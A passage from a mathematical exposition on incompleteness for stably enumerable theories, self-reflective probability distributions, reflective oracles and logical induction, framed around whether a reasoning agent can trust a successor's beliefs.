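Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, proves the theorem again for the system of sentences that a revising program stably asserts. This system need not be closed under logical deduction. If it proves the axioms of PA and is *1-consistent* (equivalently, Σ1-sound), it does not prove its own 1-consistency.

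Jeroslow, Chao and Seraji, and Kikuchi and Kurahashi had all extended the second incompleteness theorem to systems no program can list before Savelyev did. Savelyev is "not aware of any previous results" of this kind, and the abstract presents this one as the first. Savelyev recommends a paper by Salehi and Seraji on the first incompleteness theorem, but seems to have missed the one Seraji wrote with Chao on the second. Dropping the requirement of logical closure does not add much either, because Chao and Seraji also restrict only the axioms, and the consequences of a stably enumerable set of axioms are again stably enumerable.

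The proof is still worth knowing, because it constructs an unprovable truth from the program itself.

1. Modify the program so that it also asserts every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample.
2. The modified system contains all true Π1 sentences, so it proves all true Σ2 sentences. If the original system is 1-consistent, the modified one is consistent.
3. Let α be a sentence equivalent to "the modified system does not prove α". Savelyev constructs it directly from Turing machines instead of using the diagonal lemma.
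4. Suppose that the original system proves α. Then the modified system proves α as well, and "the modified system proves α" is a true Σ2 sentence. By step 2, the modified system proves this sentence and therefore refutes α, so it is inconsistent.

Therefore, if the original system is 1-consistent, it does not prove α, and neither does the modified system, so α is true. PA can carry out this argument, so a system containing PA that proved its own 1-consistency would also prove α.

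### Does the theorem apply to humanity?

Savelyev applies the theorem to humanity's mathematical output. Let H be the set of arithmetical sentences that humanity, over unlimited time, asserts at some point and never afterwards withdraws, with assertions determined by majority consensus. Savelyev concludes that if H proves the axioms of PA and is 1-consistent, then either the human brain relies on processes that no Turing machine can compute, or there is a true sentence of arithmetic that H does not prove.

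This is a version of a disjunction that Gödel proposed for an idealised mathematician. Gödel's version assumes that a program can list the output of a computable mind. Savelyev objects that this assumption fails for a mind that corrects itself, because H may be impossible to list even if a program could simulate every step of human history. The objection is sound, and a theorem about stably enumerable systems is the right kind of theorem for this case, but the premises about humanity are less secure.

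Savelyev's theorem applies to H only if humanity never dies out. Otherwise H is finite, and a finite, consistent set of arithmetical sentences can't prove all the axioms of PA, which the theorem requires H to do. Gödel's original theorem would still apply to a finite H if it contained enough arithmetic.

Savelyev assumes as an axiom that H is stably enumerable if the physical processes behind it are computable, and allows these processes to include random ones with computable probabilities. But if mathematicians settled an endless series of independent questions by tossing coins and never reconsidered the results, H would almost certainly not be stably enumerable, because there are only countably many stably enumerable sets and each has probability zero of matching all the tosses.

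We can repair this by replacing H with the set of sentences that humanity will permanently assert with probability above 1/2. This set is stably enumerable if the probabilities are computable. However, the theorem would then be about what humanity is likely to conclude rather than what it does conclude.

Majority opinion can be inconsistent even if each individual's opinions are consistent. Suppose that a third of mathematicians accept both A and B, a third accept A and reject B, and a third accept B and reject A. Then two thirds accept A, two thirds accept B, and two thirds reject "A and B". If nothing ever settles the dispute, H contains all three majority opinions.

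Savelyev finds it "rather inconceivable" that H is not 1-consistent, because human knowledge appears to converge on truth. But the evidence for convergence is largely mistakes that people eventually found, and no calculation ever exposes a false claim that a program halts. An earlier version of the paper, *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems* (Savelyev 2020), suggests that humanity can safely consider more and more powerful axioms if the explicit goal is stable consistency, or perhaps stable 1-consistency. Watching for contradictions is not enough to ensure stable 1-consistency, because PA plus "PA is inconsistent" would never produce a contradiction, even though its extra axiom is a false Σ1 sentence.

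Suppose that all the premises hold and that someone writes out a program that generates humanity's assertions and withdrawals. The statement that this program's stable assertions are 1-consistent would then be a true sentence of arithmetic that H does not prove. Savelyev is confident that humanity converges on truth, but humanity could never permanently establish that premise in this precise form.

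### Theories that describe themselves as empty

The theorem assumes that T is Σ1-sound, and without this assumption it is false. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and describe the axioms of T by the following formula:

σ(x): x is on the usual list of T's axioms, and PA is consistent.

Since PA is consistent, the second condition makes no difference, and the sentences satisfying σ are exactly the axioms of T. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, so it proves that nothing satisfies σ and hence that the theory σ describes has no axioms. For every n, PA proves that a theory without axioms is Σn-sound, because such a theory proves only logical truths. Under this description of its axioms, T therefore proves its own Σn-soundness for every n, although it is not even Σ1-sound.

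Suzuki and Yokoyama show that the same trick works for every stably enumerable theory that contains PA and is not Σ1-sound. Such a theory proves some false Π2 sentence θ. Adding the condition "and θ is false" to any correct Σ2 description of its axioms gives another correct Σ2 description, but the theory proves that nothing satisfies the new one. Conversely, a Σ1-sound theory never proves that nothing satisfies a correct Σ2 description of its axioms. If it did, it would prove of one of its own axioms that it is not an axiom, which is a false Π2 sentence, and a Σ1-sound theory cannot prove one.

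Together with the theorem, this gives an exact test. A stably enumerable theory is Σ1-sound if and only if it does not prove its own Σ1-soundness under any Σ2 description of its axioms. Kikuchi and Kurahashi had already established this for extensions of PA. So if a successor's theory proves its own Σ1-soundness under a correct Σ2 description of its axioms, a parent that is shown the proof should conclude that the theory is *not* Σ1-sound.

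The forum post *Relativized Definitions as a Method to Sidestep the Löbian Obstacle* proposes exploiting the fact that two formulas can define the same set even though Gödel's second theorem applies to only one of them. Feferman's reasoner provides such a pair. But unsound theories also have descriptions to which the theorem does not apply, and with these they can prove much more about themselves than Feferman's reasoner can. A parent would need to know why a given description makes the proof possible. Feferman's description matches the design of a program, whereas under the description σ, T proves that none of its axioms is an axiom.

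The choice of description can also make consistency harder to prove. Suppose θ is a true Π2 sentence that T does not prove, and we change the description of T's axioms to "x is an axiom of T, or θ is false". The new description is correct because θ is true. If θ were false, every sentence would be an axiom and the theory would be inconsistent. The new consistency statement therefore implies θ, so T cannot prove that statement. Kikuchi and Kurahashi show that every Σ1-sound, stably enumerable theory containing PA has some description under which it neither proves nor refutes its own consistency.

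### Two theories that prove each other consistent

A theory can prove its own consistency even when nothing is wrong with it or with its description. Suzuki and Yokoyama give an example, which they say essentially comes from Karl-Georg Niebergall's *“Natural” representations and extensions of Gödel's second theorem* (2005). Their version covers all levels and starts from IΣ1. We take the lowest level and start from PA.

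The first theory is again U, which is PA plus all true Π1 sentences. The second theory, V, is PA plus the single axiom "PA is Σ1-sound". Both are sound, and neither can prove its own consistency. Let W be the set of sentences that U and V both prove.

1. PA is Σ1-sound exactly when it is consistent with all true Π1 sentences, which means exactly when U is consistent. PA proves this equivalence, so V proves Con(U).
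2. V is consistent and a program can list it, so Con(V) is a true Π1 sentence. It is therefore an axiom of U.
3. W contains a contradiction only if U and V both do. So Con(W) is equivalent to "U is consistent or V is consistent", and PA proves this equivalence too.
4. V proves the first half of this disjunction, and U proves the second half. So both prove Con(W), which means that Con(W) is in W.

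W is sound because U is sound. PA also proves that W contains PA, but it cannot prove that Feferman's reasoner does. The generalised theorem therefore cannot be strengthened from Σ1-soundness to consistency, even for sound theories.

W is stably enumerable, because a program can accept a sentence while it has both a proof of it in V and a proof of it from PA and Π1 sentences for which it has found no counterexample. For a sentence outside W, the program may keep finding proofs of the second kind and withdrawing them when counterexamples appear, so this procedure does not show that W is limit-computable.

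Two consistent theories that contain PA cannot prove each other consistent if programs can list both of them. Suppose two such theories, X and Y, did prove each other consistent. We can then argue inside X. If X were inconsistent, this would be a true Σ1 sentence, so Y would prove it. But Y also proves Con(X), so Y would be inconsistent, which contradicts Con(Y), a theorem of X. X therefore proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The example above avoids this because no program can list U. "U is inconsistent" is a Σ2 sentence, and V might fail to prove it even if it were true.

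W does not prove its own Σ1-soundness, as the general theorem requires. We can also show this directly. If W is Σ1-sound, then so is PA, and hence U is consistent. So if W proved its own Σ1-soundness, U would prove Con(U), which it cannot do.

W proves Con(W), but it does not prove "W proves Con(W)". If it did, V would prove this too, and we could reason in V as follows.

1. Suppose that V is inconsistent. This is a Σ1 sentence, so U proves it.
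2. Since W proves Con(W), U proves that U or V is consistent. With step 1, U proves that U is consistent.
3. PA proves Gödel's theorem for U in the form "if U proves Con(U), then U is inconsistent". So U is inconsistent, which contradicts step 1 of the construction, where V proved Con(U).

V would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible. So W fails the derivability condition D1, as C does, but W does so without proving anything false about itself. An agent whose settled beliefs were W would correctly believe that those beliefs were consistent, but W would not prove that this belief was one of them.

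In the table, every theory contains PA.

| Kind of theory | Self-trust it can prove | Self-trust it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and computably listed, with the usual description | Consistency of each finite part of its axioms | Consistency |
| PA, under the description of Feferman's reasoner | Consistency, and the truth of settled Π1 beliefs | Σ1-soundness |
| The complete, limit-computable theory C | Consistency | Σ1-soundness, which it disproves |
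| The common part W of U and V | Consistency | Σ1-soundness, and that it proves its own consistency |
| Any Σ1-sound, stably enumerable theory | Consistency, in some cases and under some descriptions | Σ1-soundness, under every correct Σ2 description |
| Any stably enumerable theory that is not Σ1-sound | Σn-soundness for every n, under a description by which it proves itself empty | None of these, but the proofs are no evidence of soundness |
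| The complete theory C′, which needs two nested limits | Σ1-soundness | Σ2-soundness |

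## Probabilities that describe themselves correctly in the limit

A Σ1-sound revising theory cannot prove that its Σ1 theorems are true. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences can instead describe its own probabilities correctly, for every sentence and to within any margin of error above zero. A program can approximate such a reasoner in the limit. But the reasoner must give probability 0 to the general statement that its probabilities are coherent and that it describes them correctly.

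### The reflection schema

Tarski's theorem implies that no language of this kind can contain a formula for its own truth. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that the obstacle is less severe for probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

We start from a base theory such as PA and add a symbol P to the language, so that a sentence can state that P(φ) is less than 1/2, where φ may itself contain P. The base theory has no axioms about P. The reasoner's probabilities must be coherent over the base theory, and they must satisfy the following schema for every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b:

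if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P is the reasoner's actual probability outside the quotation marks and the symbol inside them. If the reasoner gives φ probability 0.73, it is certain that P(φ) is between 0.72 and 0.74, and it is equally certain of every narrower interval around 0.73.

The schema also rules out mistakes about the reasoner's own probabilities. If the reasoner gives φ probability 0.73, it cannot coherently think there is some chance that P(φ) is at least 0.8, because the schema makes it certain that P(φ) is below 0.8. In general, if the reasoner gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive.

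### "My probability is below 1/2"

By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G that the base theory proves equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2".

- Suppose the reasoner gives G a probability below 1/2. By the schema it is certain of "P(G) < 1/2", and therefore of G. So its probability for G is 1, which is not below 1/2.
- Suppose it gives G a probability above 1/2. Then it is certain of "P(G) > 1/2", and therefore of "not G". So its probability for G is 0, which is not above 1/2.

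The probability of G must therefore be exactly 1/2, and G is false. A reasoner that knew the exact value would be certain of "not G", so its probability for G would be 0, which contradicts the value 1/2. This contradiction would arise if the schema applied to closed intervals, a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, because a and b could then both be 1/2. With open intervals, the reasoner is certain only that P(G) is within ε of 1/2, for every positive rational ε. It can therefore give probability 1/2 to each of "P(G) < 1/2" and "P(G) ≥ 1/2".

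Yudkowsky describes a version with 30% in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). The reasoner thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over, but it is certain that the probability is over 0.2999.

Over a base theory with ordinary facts about real numbers, "P(G) < 1/2" is equivalent to "for some n, P(G) < 1/2 − 1/n". The reasoner gives this sentence probability 1/2, even though for each particular n it is certain that P(G) is not below 1/2 − 1/n. The procrastinating agent's beliefs about pressing its button had the same defect, except that it was fully confident it would press the button on some day.

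The schema must cover sentences that contain P. An early statement of the theorem covered only the original language, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this made the theorem trivial, since we could give every sentence probability 0 or 1. The error was a typo, and the proof already established the stronger claim. In the enlarged language, G rules out the trivial solution.

Another approach keeps self-knowledge precise but changes how we state it. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* states such principles with a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that φ has at least a certain probability, then the reasoner is certain of this. The proposal follows Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences like the liar may be neither true nor false.

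### A fixed point without an algorithm

The existence proof for the schema starts from an arbitrary coherent distribution Q. Let F(Q) be the set of coherent distributions that describe Q correctly, meaning they give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever a < Q(φ) < b. A distribution Q satisfies the schema if Q is in F(Q).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that there is such a distribution if certain conditions hold. The coherent distributions form a suitable space (non-empty, compact and convex), so it remains to check three properties of F:

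- **F(Q) is never empty.** Interpret the symbol P as Q. All the sentences that describe Q are then true, so the distribution that gives probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one is in F(Q).
- **F(Q) is convex.** If two distributions are certain of the same sentences, then so is any weighted average of them.
- **F has a closed graph.** Suppose that Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q, that each Rₙ is in F(Qₙ), and that the Rₙ converge to R. If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b from some n on, because the inequalities are strict. So Rₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" from then on, and R does too. Hence R is in F(Q).

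The third property would fail for closed intervals, since the values Qₙ(φ) could approach b from above while all staying greater than b.

G illustrates the theorem. Every distribution in F(Q) gives G probability 1 if Q(G) is below 1/2, and probability 0 if Q(G) is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, any probability is allowed. The graph of allowed probabilities against Q(G) therefore steps down from 1 to 0 along a vertical line, which the diagonal crosses at 1/2. With closed intervals, the only possible value at 1/2 would be 0, so the vertical line would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

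Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges this, and adds that the Löbian obstacle will not be resolved until there is a computably specified version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. A commenter made the related objection that nobody had shown that P is definable in the original language. The reasoner describes itself with a symbol that we have agreed to interpret as its probabilities, whereas a parent judging a successor has only the successor's code.

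### A distribution that refers to its own definition

Christiano therefore asked whether a formula could define a distribution that satisfies the schema for that same formula. In *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat (2015) construct such a distribution, which a program can approximate by revising its estimates.

D is the distribution and T is the base theory. The construction no longer uses a special symbol, and "a < D(φ) < b" is an ordinary sentence about the output of a particular procedure. The procedure has access to a halting oracle, which correctly answers every question about whether a program halts. The procedure's definition can refer to itself by the usual diagonal methods.

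F(Q) may now be empty. T had no axioms about the symbol P, so any interpretation of P was compatible with T. But D has a definition, and T might prove something about it. If T proves that D(φ) is below 0.3, and Q(φ) is 0.8, no distribution coherent over T can describe Q correctly.

Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat solve this by defining D so that T cannot determine D's behaviour. The definition begins with a list of all finite *specifications* of that behaviour. Each specification assigns an open interval to each of finitely many sentences. The procedure checks whether T refutes any specification. If T does, the procedure takes the first refutation and outputs values that satisfy the refuted specification.

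If T refuted a specification, D would satisfy the first one refuted, and T could prove this by a finite calculation. T would then both prove and refute that specification, which is impossible if T is consistent. So T never refutes any specification, and the procedure always goes on to its second part. Decision theory has a similar device, in which an agent takes any action that it proves it will not take, so that no such proof can exist.

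T is therefore compatible with a correct description of any Q, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many intervals, and T would then refute a specification. So F(Q) is never empty, and Kakutani's theorem again gives a fixed point.

The second part of the procedure computes one:

1. It writes down a theory of an unknown distribution p. The axioms state that p is coherent over T and that, whenever a < p(φ) < b, p gives probability 1 to "a < D(φ) < b". This theory is consistent because a fixed point exists.
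2. It completes the theory by the same procedure that we used to complete PA. The halting oracle decides whether each new sentence is consistent with those already accepted.
3. To find D(φ), it looks in the completed theory for smaller and smaller intervals containing p(φ), and widens each of them slightly. D(φ) is the one real number that lies in all the widened intervals.

The widening is necessary because a complete theory can contain "p(φ) > 0" as well as "p(φ) < 1/n" for every n. The intervals from 0 to 1/n, without their endpoints, have no number in common. After widening, 0 is the only number they have in common, so D(φ) is 0.

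The schema still holds after this rounding. If D(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then in the completed theory p(φ) also lies between a and b, and by the axioms in step 1, p assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < D(φ) < b". D therefore does too.

By the limit lemma, a program without the oracle can approximate D by guessing the oracle's answers and revising them. For the sentence G that now means "D(G) < 1/2", the program's values converge to 1/2. G is an ordinary false sentence of arithmetic, but the reasoner never becomes certain that the limit is exactly 1/2, so it gives G probability 1/2 forever.

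### Why no computable distribution would do

Limit-computability is the best we can hope for here, even without the self-reference in the schema. Suppose a program could compute a coherent distribution over T to any desired precision. For each sentence, we could run the program until it excluded either 0 or 1 as the probability, which it must eventually do. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "the program excludes 1 for δ before it excludes 0".

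If the program excludes 1 first, T can check this calculation and prove δ, so δ has probability 1. If the program excludes 0 first, T refutes δ, so δ has probability 0. In both cases the program has excluded the correct value.

No reflective distribution can be approximated from below. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat left this open, though they suspected it might be easy to prove. The probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. A program that approached every probability from below could therefore calculate all of them to any precision, which we have just ruled out.

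### What the reasoner cannot believe about itself

Let R be the statement that D is coherent over T and satisfies the schema for all sentences and all intervals. R is true, but D cannot give it probability 1. If it did, the reasoner would be certain that D(G) = 1/2, because T can prove this from R. The reasoner would then be certain of "not G", so D(G) would be 0, which contradicts D(G) = 1/2.

The same argument works for any rational threshold r between 0 and 1. If Gᵣ is equivalent to "D(Gᵣ) < r", then Gᵣ has probability exactly r. T proves that R implies "not Gᵣ", so the probability of R is at most 1 − r. Since r can be as close to 1 as we like, the probability of R is 0.

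An inconsistent theory has no coherent distributions, so R implies that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem T does not prove R. If T is strong enough to formalise the construction, it does prove that Con(T) implies R. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat conclude that the distribution cannot give Con(T) probability 1. The argument with Gᵣ also shows that it gives Con(T) probability 0, even though T is consistent. This is a worse error than the one every limit-computable, coherent distribution must make, which is to give some true Π1 sentence probability less than 1.

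T also refutes no specification, so it cannot even rule out that D gives 0 = 1 a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, although the reasoner is certain that this probability is below 0.01. A parent that reasons in T can therefore prove almost nothing useful about a successor that uses D.

A parent that itself uses D does better, but only for one sentence at a time. For any particular setting of the water tank, the parent is certain that the successor's final probability of safety agrees with its own to within any margin. But the parent needed certainty about a general statement covering all settings, and the schema does not guarantee that. The statement R shows how badly certainty about individual cases can fail to extend to a general statement.

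Coherence and reflection also do not ensure good decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers an agent that can choose a safe payoff of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 if a particular sentence is false and 0 if it is true. The sentence is the version of G with threshold 0.1, so it has probability 0.1 and the gamble should be worth 9. But the agent may be certain that it will take the safe payoff, and may believe that the sentence would probably be true if it gambled. It then takes the safe payoff, which confirms its certainty. No condition on the distribution excludes this, because the schema need not hold conditional on an action to which the agent gives probability 0.

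### Christiano's reply and the open questions

Christiano commented that the construction was more technical than illuminating but probably a necessary step. He was not troubled by how little T proves about the distribution. He argued that we can condition the distribution on observations of its own behaviour, as long as it does not assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself.

D fails this standard because it gives probability 0 to R, which is true, and no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Christiano's proposed next step addresses this problem. He wanted a distribution that satisfies a reflection principle and gives that principle a positive probability, and he noted that this would require a weaker principle.

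His candidate principle is that the reasoner's expectation of a quantity should equal its expectation of that expectation. Under this principle, the probability of G no longer has to be 1/2. The reasoner could give G probability 0.4 while believing there is a 40% chance that this probability is 0.25 and a 60% chance that it is 0.5. The average is 0.4, as the principle requires. The reasoner therefore can't work out whether G is true from knowing that it satisfies the principle, so the argument that gave R probability 0 does not apply. The drawback is that the reasoner may be wrong about its own probability by a wide margin.

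Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat conjectured that their method could produce a distribution satisfying a principle of this kind that Fallenstein had proposed. The title of a follow-up post from December 2015, *Existence of distributions that are expectation-reflective and know it*, claims that self-knowledge is possible for expectations.

Other questions on their list concern usefulness. One is whether a definable reflective distribution can be coherent over a theory that proves helpful facts about it. Another is which weaker forms of reflection a computable reasoner can satisfy; logical inductors satisfy some while they are still revising their probabilities. A third is which reflective properties an agent needs in order to verify its own decisions.

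### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, apply a similar idea to programs instead of sentences. They wanted a foundation for game theory in which the other players are an ordinary part of an agent's environment. Given a threshold p and a program with possible outputs 0 and 1, which may itself consult the oracle, Leike and colleagues require the following:

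- If the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.
- Otherwise the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

The freedom at the exact threshold serves the same purpose as the open interval in the schema. The third case also covers programs that may run forever without an output, which limits what we can learn from the oracle's answers.

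Suppose a program simulates the water tank at some setting, outputs 1 if the tank overflows, and runs forever otherwise. We ask the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If the tank overflows, the oracle must answer 1, so an answer of 0 shows that the setting is safe. But if the setting is safe, the program has no output and the oracle may answer either way, so an answer of 1 doesn't settle whether the tank overflows.

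For a program that outputs 1 when a button gets pressed, no answer can show that the button will be pressed. As with Feferman's reasoner, we can rely on some conclusions that an event will never happen, but not on a conclusion that one will.

The oracle cannot identify all the safe settings, because no program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues derive this from the existence of a limit-computable reflective oracle. If a program could solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, it could calculate how the limit-computable oracle answers a question about the program itself, and then output the opposite. Its output would not be random, so the oracle would have to be right about it, which is a contradiction.

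Wyeth and colleagues recall that, after the original existence proof, it seemed that the resulting probabilities might not be expressible anywhere in the hierarchy of Σn and Πn classes. They also note that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because when a program never halts, an oracle can use the missing probability to encode an arbitrary distribution.

### An agent that predicts its own policy

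A reflective oracle also lets an agent have consistent beliefs about its own policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Wyeth and colleagues show this for Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions the same way it predicts its environment, instead of planning a whole sequence of future actions. It then chooses the present action with the highest expected reward, assuming those predictions are right.

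Such an agent needs a class of policies to spread its beliefs over, and that class should include the policy it actually follows. This is hard to arrange for ordinary programs, because predicting every policy in a class usually takes more computing power than any of those policies uses.

With a reflective oracle, the agent and every policy in the class can consult the same oracle. To choose between two actions, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better, then queries the oracle on this program. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal.

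The agent's own policy is therefore in the class, and the agent gives it positive weight in its beliefs about itself. The result holds for computable environments and for environments that consult the same oracle, and the agent is limit-computable if the oracle is. Wyeth and colleagues do not prove that Self-AIXI eventually behaves optimally. The existing argument that it does depends on a technical condition that nobody has established for any class of policies and environments.

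### What a provisional oracle gets right

The search for a limit-computable reflective oracle builds larger and larger tables of provisional answers, each of which must already be partly reflective.

To test a table at level k, which gives the first k questions probabilities in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, we run their programs for k steps each. When a program asks a question to which the table assigns probability t, it receives the answer 1 with probability t − 2⁻ᵏ and the answer 0 with probability 1 − t − 2⁻ᵏ, counting negative numbers as 0. In the remaining cases it stops without an output. It also stops if it asks a question that is not yet in the table. All these rules can only lower the estimated probability of each output. The table is *k-partially reflective* if it meets two conditions for each of the first k questions:

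- If the estimated probability of output 1 is already greater than p, the table answers 1 with certainty.
- If the estimated probability of output 0 is already greater than 1 − p, the table answers 0 with certainty.

A table at the next level may change each earlier answer by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. This is small enough that the estimates never fall as the tables grow, so a conflict at one level never disappears later and the search can discard the table for good. (The subtraction of 2⁻ᵏ is from Wyeth and colleagues. The 2016 paper subtracts half as much, which is too little to guarantee this.)

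Consider the program that asks which of its outputs is more likely and then produces the other. Suppose that its question is among the first three and that it finishes within three steps. At level 3, if a table answers 1 with probability 3/4, the estimated probability that the program outputs 0 is 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8. This is more than 1/2, so the table should have answered 0, and the search discards it. A table that answers 1 with probability 5/8 passes, because the estimate is then exactly 1/2. The probabilities that pass are 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 at level 3, and 15/32, 1/2 and 17/32 at level 5, approaching the correct value, 1/2.

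Wyeth and colleagues need stricter tests because their programs can have more than two outputs. Their oracle has a single cutoff for each possible output of a program. It answers 1 for thresholds below the cutoff and 0 for thresholds above it, and may randomise only at the cutoff. The cutoffs for a program's outputs must add up to 1. Each table's answers must therefore never increase as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold may have a random answer. For each program, the highest thresholds with answer 1 must add up to at most 1 across its outputs, and the lowest thresholds with answer 0 must add up to at least 1.

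In the version with two outputs, there are 9³ = 729 possible tables at level 3. The search never has to return to a table it has discarded, so it changes the level-3 table at most 728 times. We can calculate such a bound for every level, but we can't calculate when the last change happens.

A table can pass every test for a long time and still be completely wrong about a question. Suppose a setting of the water tank causes an overflow, but the simulation needs 1,000 steps to reach it. A table at level 10 may answer 0, and its extensions may keep doing so up to level 999. Later changes to an answer in that table add up to less than 2⁻¹⁰, so the 0 can never turn into a 1. When the overflow appears, the search has to discard all these tables and return to the level at which the question first came up. Until then, an agent that consults the current table sees a 0, which would prove the setting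 safe if it came from the final oracle.

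## What a reasoner can believe about its own later beliefs while still revising

A limit-computable reflective oracle gives reliable answers only once its search has settled, and in general no program can determine when that has happened. An agent that must act before then needs beliefs that have good properties while they are still changing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way of assigning probabilities to sentences that has many such properties, including a form of self-trust. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

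Many of the theorems are about the probability that the reasoner gives on day n to the nth sentence of an infinite list, when it has had little time to think about that sentence and may still revise its answer many times. According to these theorems, the errors in these early answers tend to 0 as n grows. This differs from the limits we have considered so far, which follow a single sentence as time passes.

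### The criterion

Each day, a slow theorem prover adds finitely many theorems of PA to a public list, and every theorem appears eventually. On day n the reasoner states a probability Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ. We treat this probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy or sell shares at that price.

A *trader* is a program that produces an order for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The order may depend on all prices up to and including day n's, but it must vary continuously with them, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a purchase into an equally large sale.

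We value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true by considering all *plausible worlds*. A plausible world is a way of labelling every sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on the list true. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

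Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the sentence appears on the list of theorems on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $50, and after that it gains 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 together, and once the disjunction is on the list, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

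The criterion weakens the requirement behind a classical argument for the probability axioms, that nobody should be able to construct a set of bets on which a rational person is sure to lose. To meet the classical requirement, a reasoner would have to know every logical fact that a bookmaker might know. A logical inductor needs to withstand only efficient traders, and only in the long run.

### Computing the prices

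Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a version that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
2. It pools the orders of all these versions, giving the kth trader with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
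3. It searches for rational prices at which the pooled order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, and states those prices.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose each sentence's price rises by the number of shares the pool would buy and falls by the number it would sell, but stays between 0 and 1. Since the orders depend continuously on the prices, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot gain. The exact fixed point may be irrational, but nearby rational prices are good enough. The order involves only finitely many sentences, so a program can test each candidate and will eventually find one that works.

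The pool gains less than $1 in total over all days. If an efficient trader exploited the prices, one of its budgeted versions would exploit them too. The pool would then gain without limit, because the other versions together can lose at most $2. So no efficient trader exploits the prices.

Each day's prices are computable because the algorithm needs only an approximate fixed point. The existence proof for the reflection schema, by contrast, gave no method for finding its fixed point.

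### Where the prices end up

For every sentence φ, the prices Pₙ(φ) converge to a limit P∞(φ). If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining more than 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

The limit P∞ is also coherent over PA. If PA proved φ but the price of φ converged to 90 cents, a trader could wait for the theorem to appear and then buy a share every day. Similar traders enforce the other probability axioms.

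The next property is called non-dogmatism:

- If PA does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1.
- If PA does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

For the second part, suppose that the price of φ tended to 0. A trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without bound. Since PA does not refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1.

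So a logical inductor never becomes certain of any true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove. Convergent and coherent reasoners in general must remain uncertain of at least some true Π1 sentences. For any sentence φ that PA leaves undecided, a logical inductor's P∞(φ) lies between C·2⁻ᴷ and 1 − C·2⁻ᴷ, where K measures the length of the shortest program that outputs φ, and C is a positive constant.

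The reasoner's probability for Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. This is better than the probability of 0 that the limit-computable reflective distribution D assigns to the consistency of its base theory, because the reasoner can still accept Con(PA) later. The reasoner's probabilities conditional on Con(PA) form a logical inductor over PA plus Con(PA).

### Belief in consistency up to any length

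The basic theorem about early answers is *provability induction*. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the theorem prover finds the proof of φₙ only long after day n. If the price of φₙ were below 99 cents on infinitely many days n, a trader could buy one such share, wait for the proof, make at least a cent in profit, and repeat.

Let Con(PA, k) be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 from PA has k symbols or fewer". For every computable function f,

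Pₙ(Con(PA, f(n))) tends to 1.

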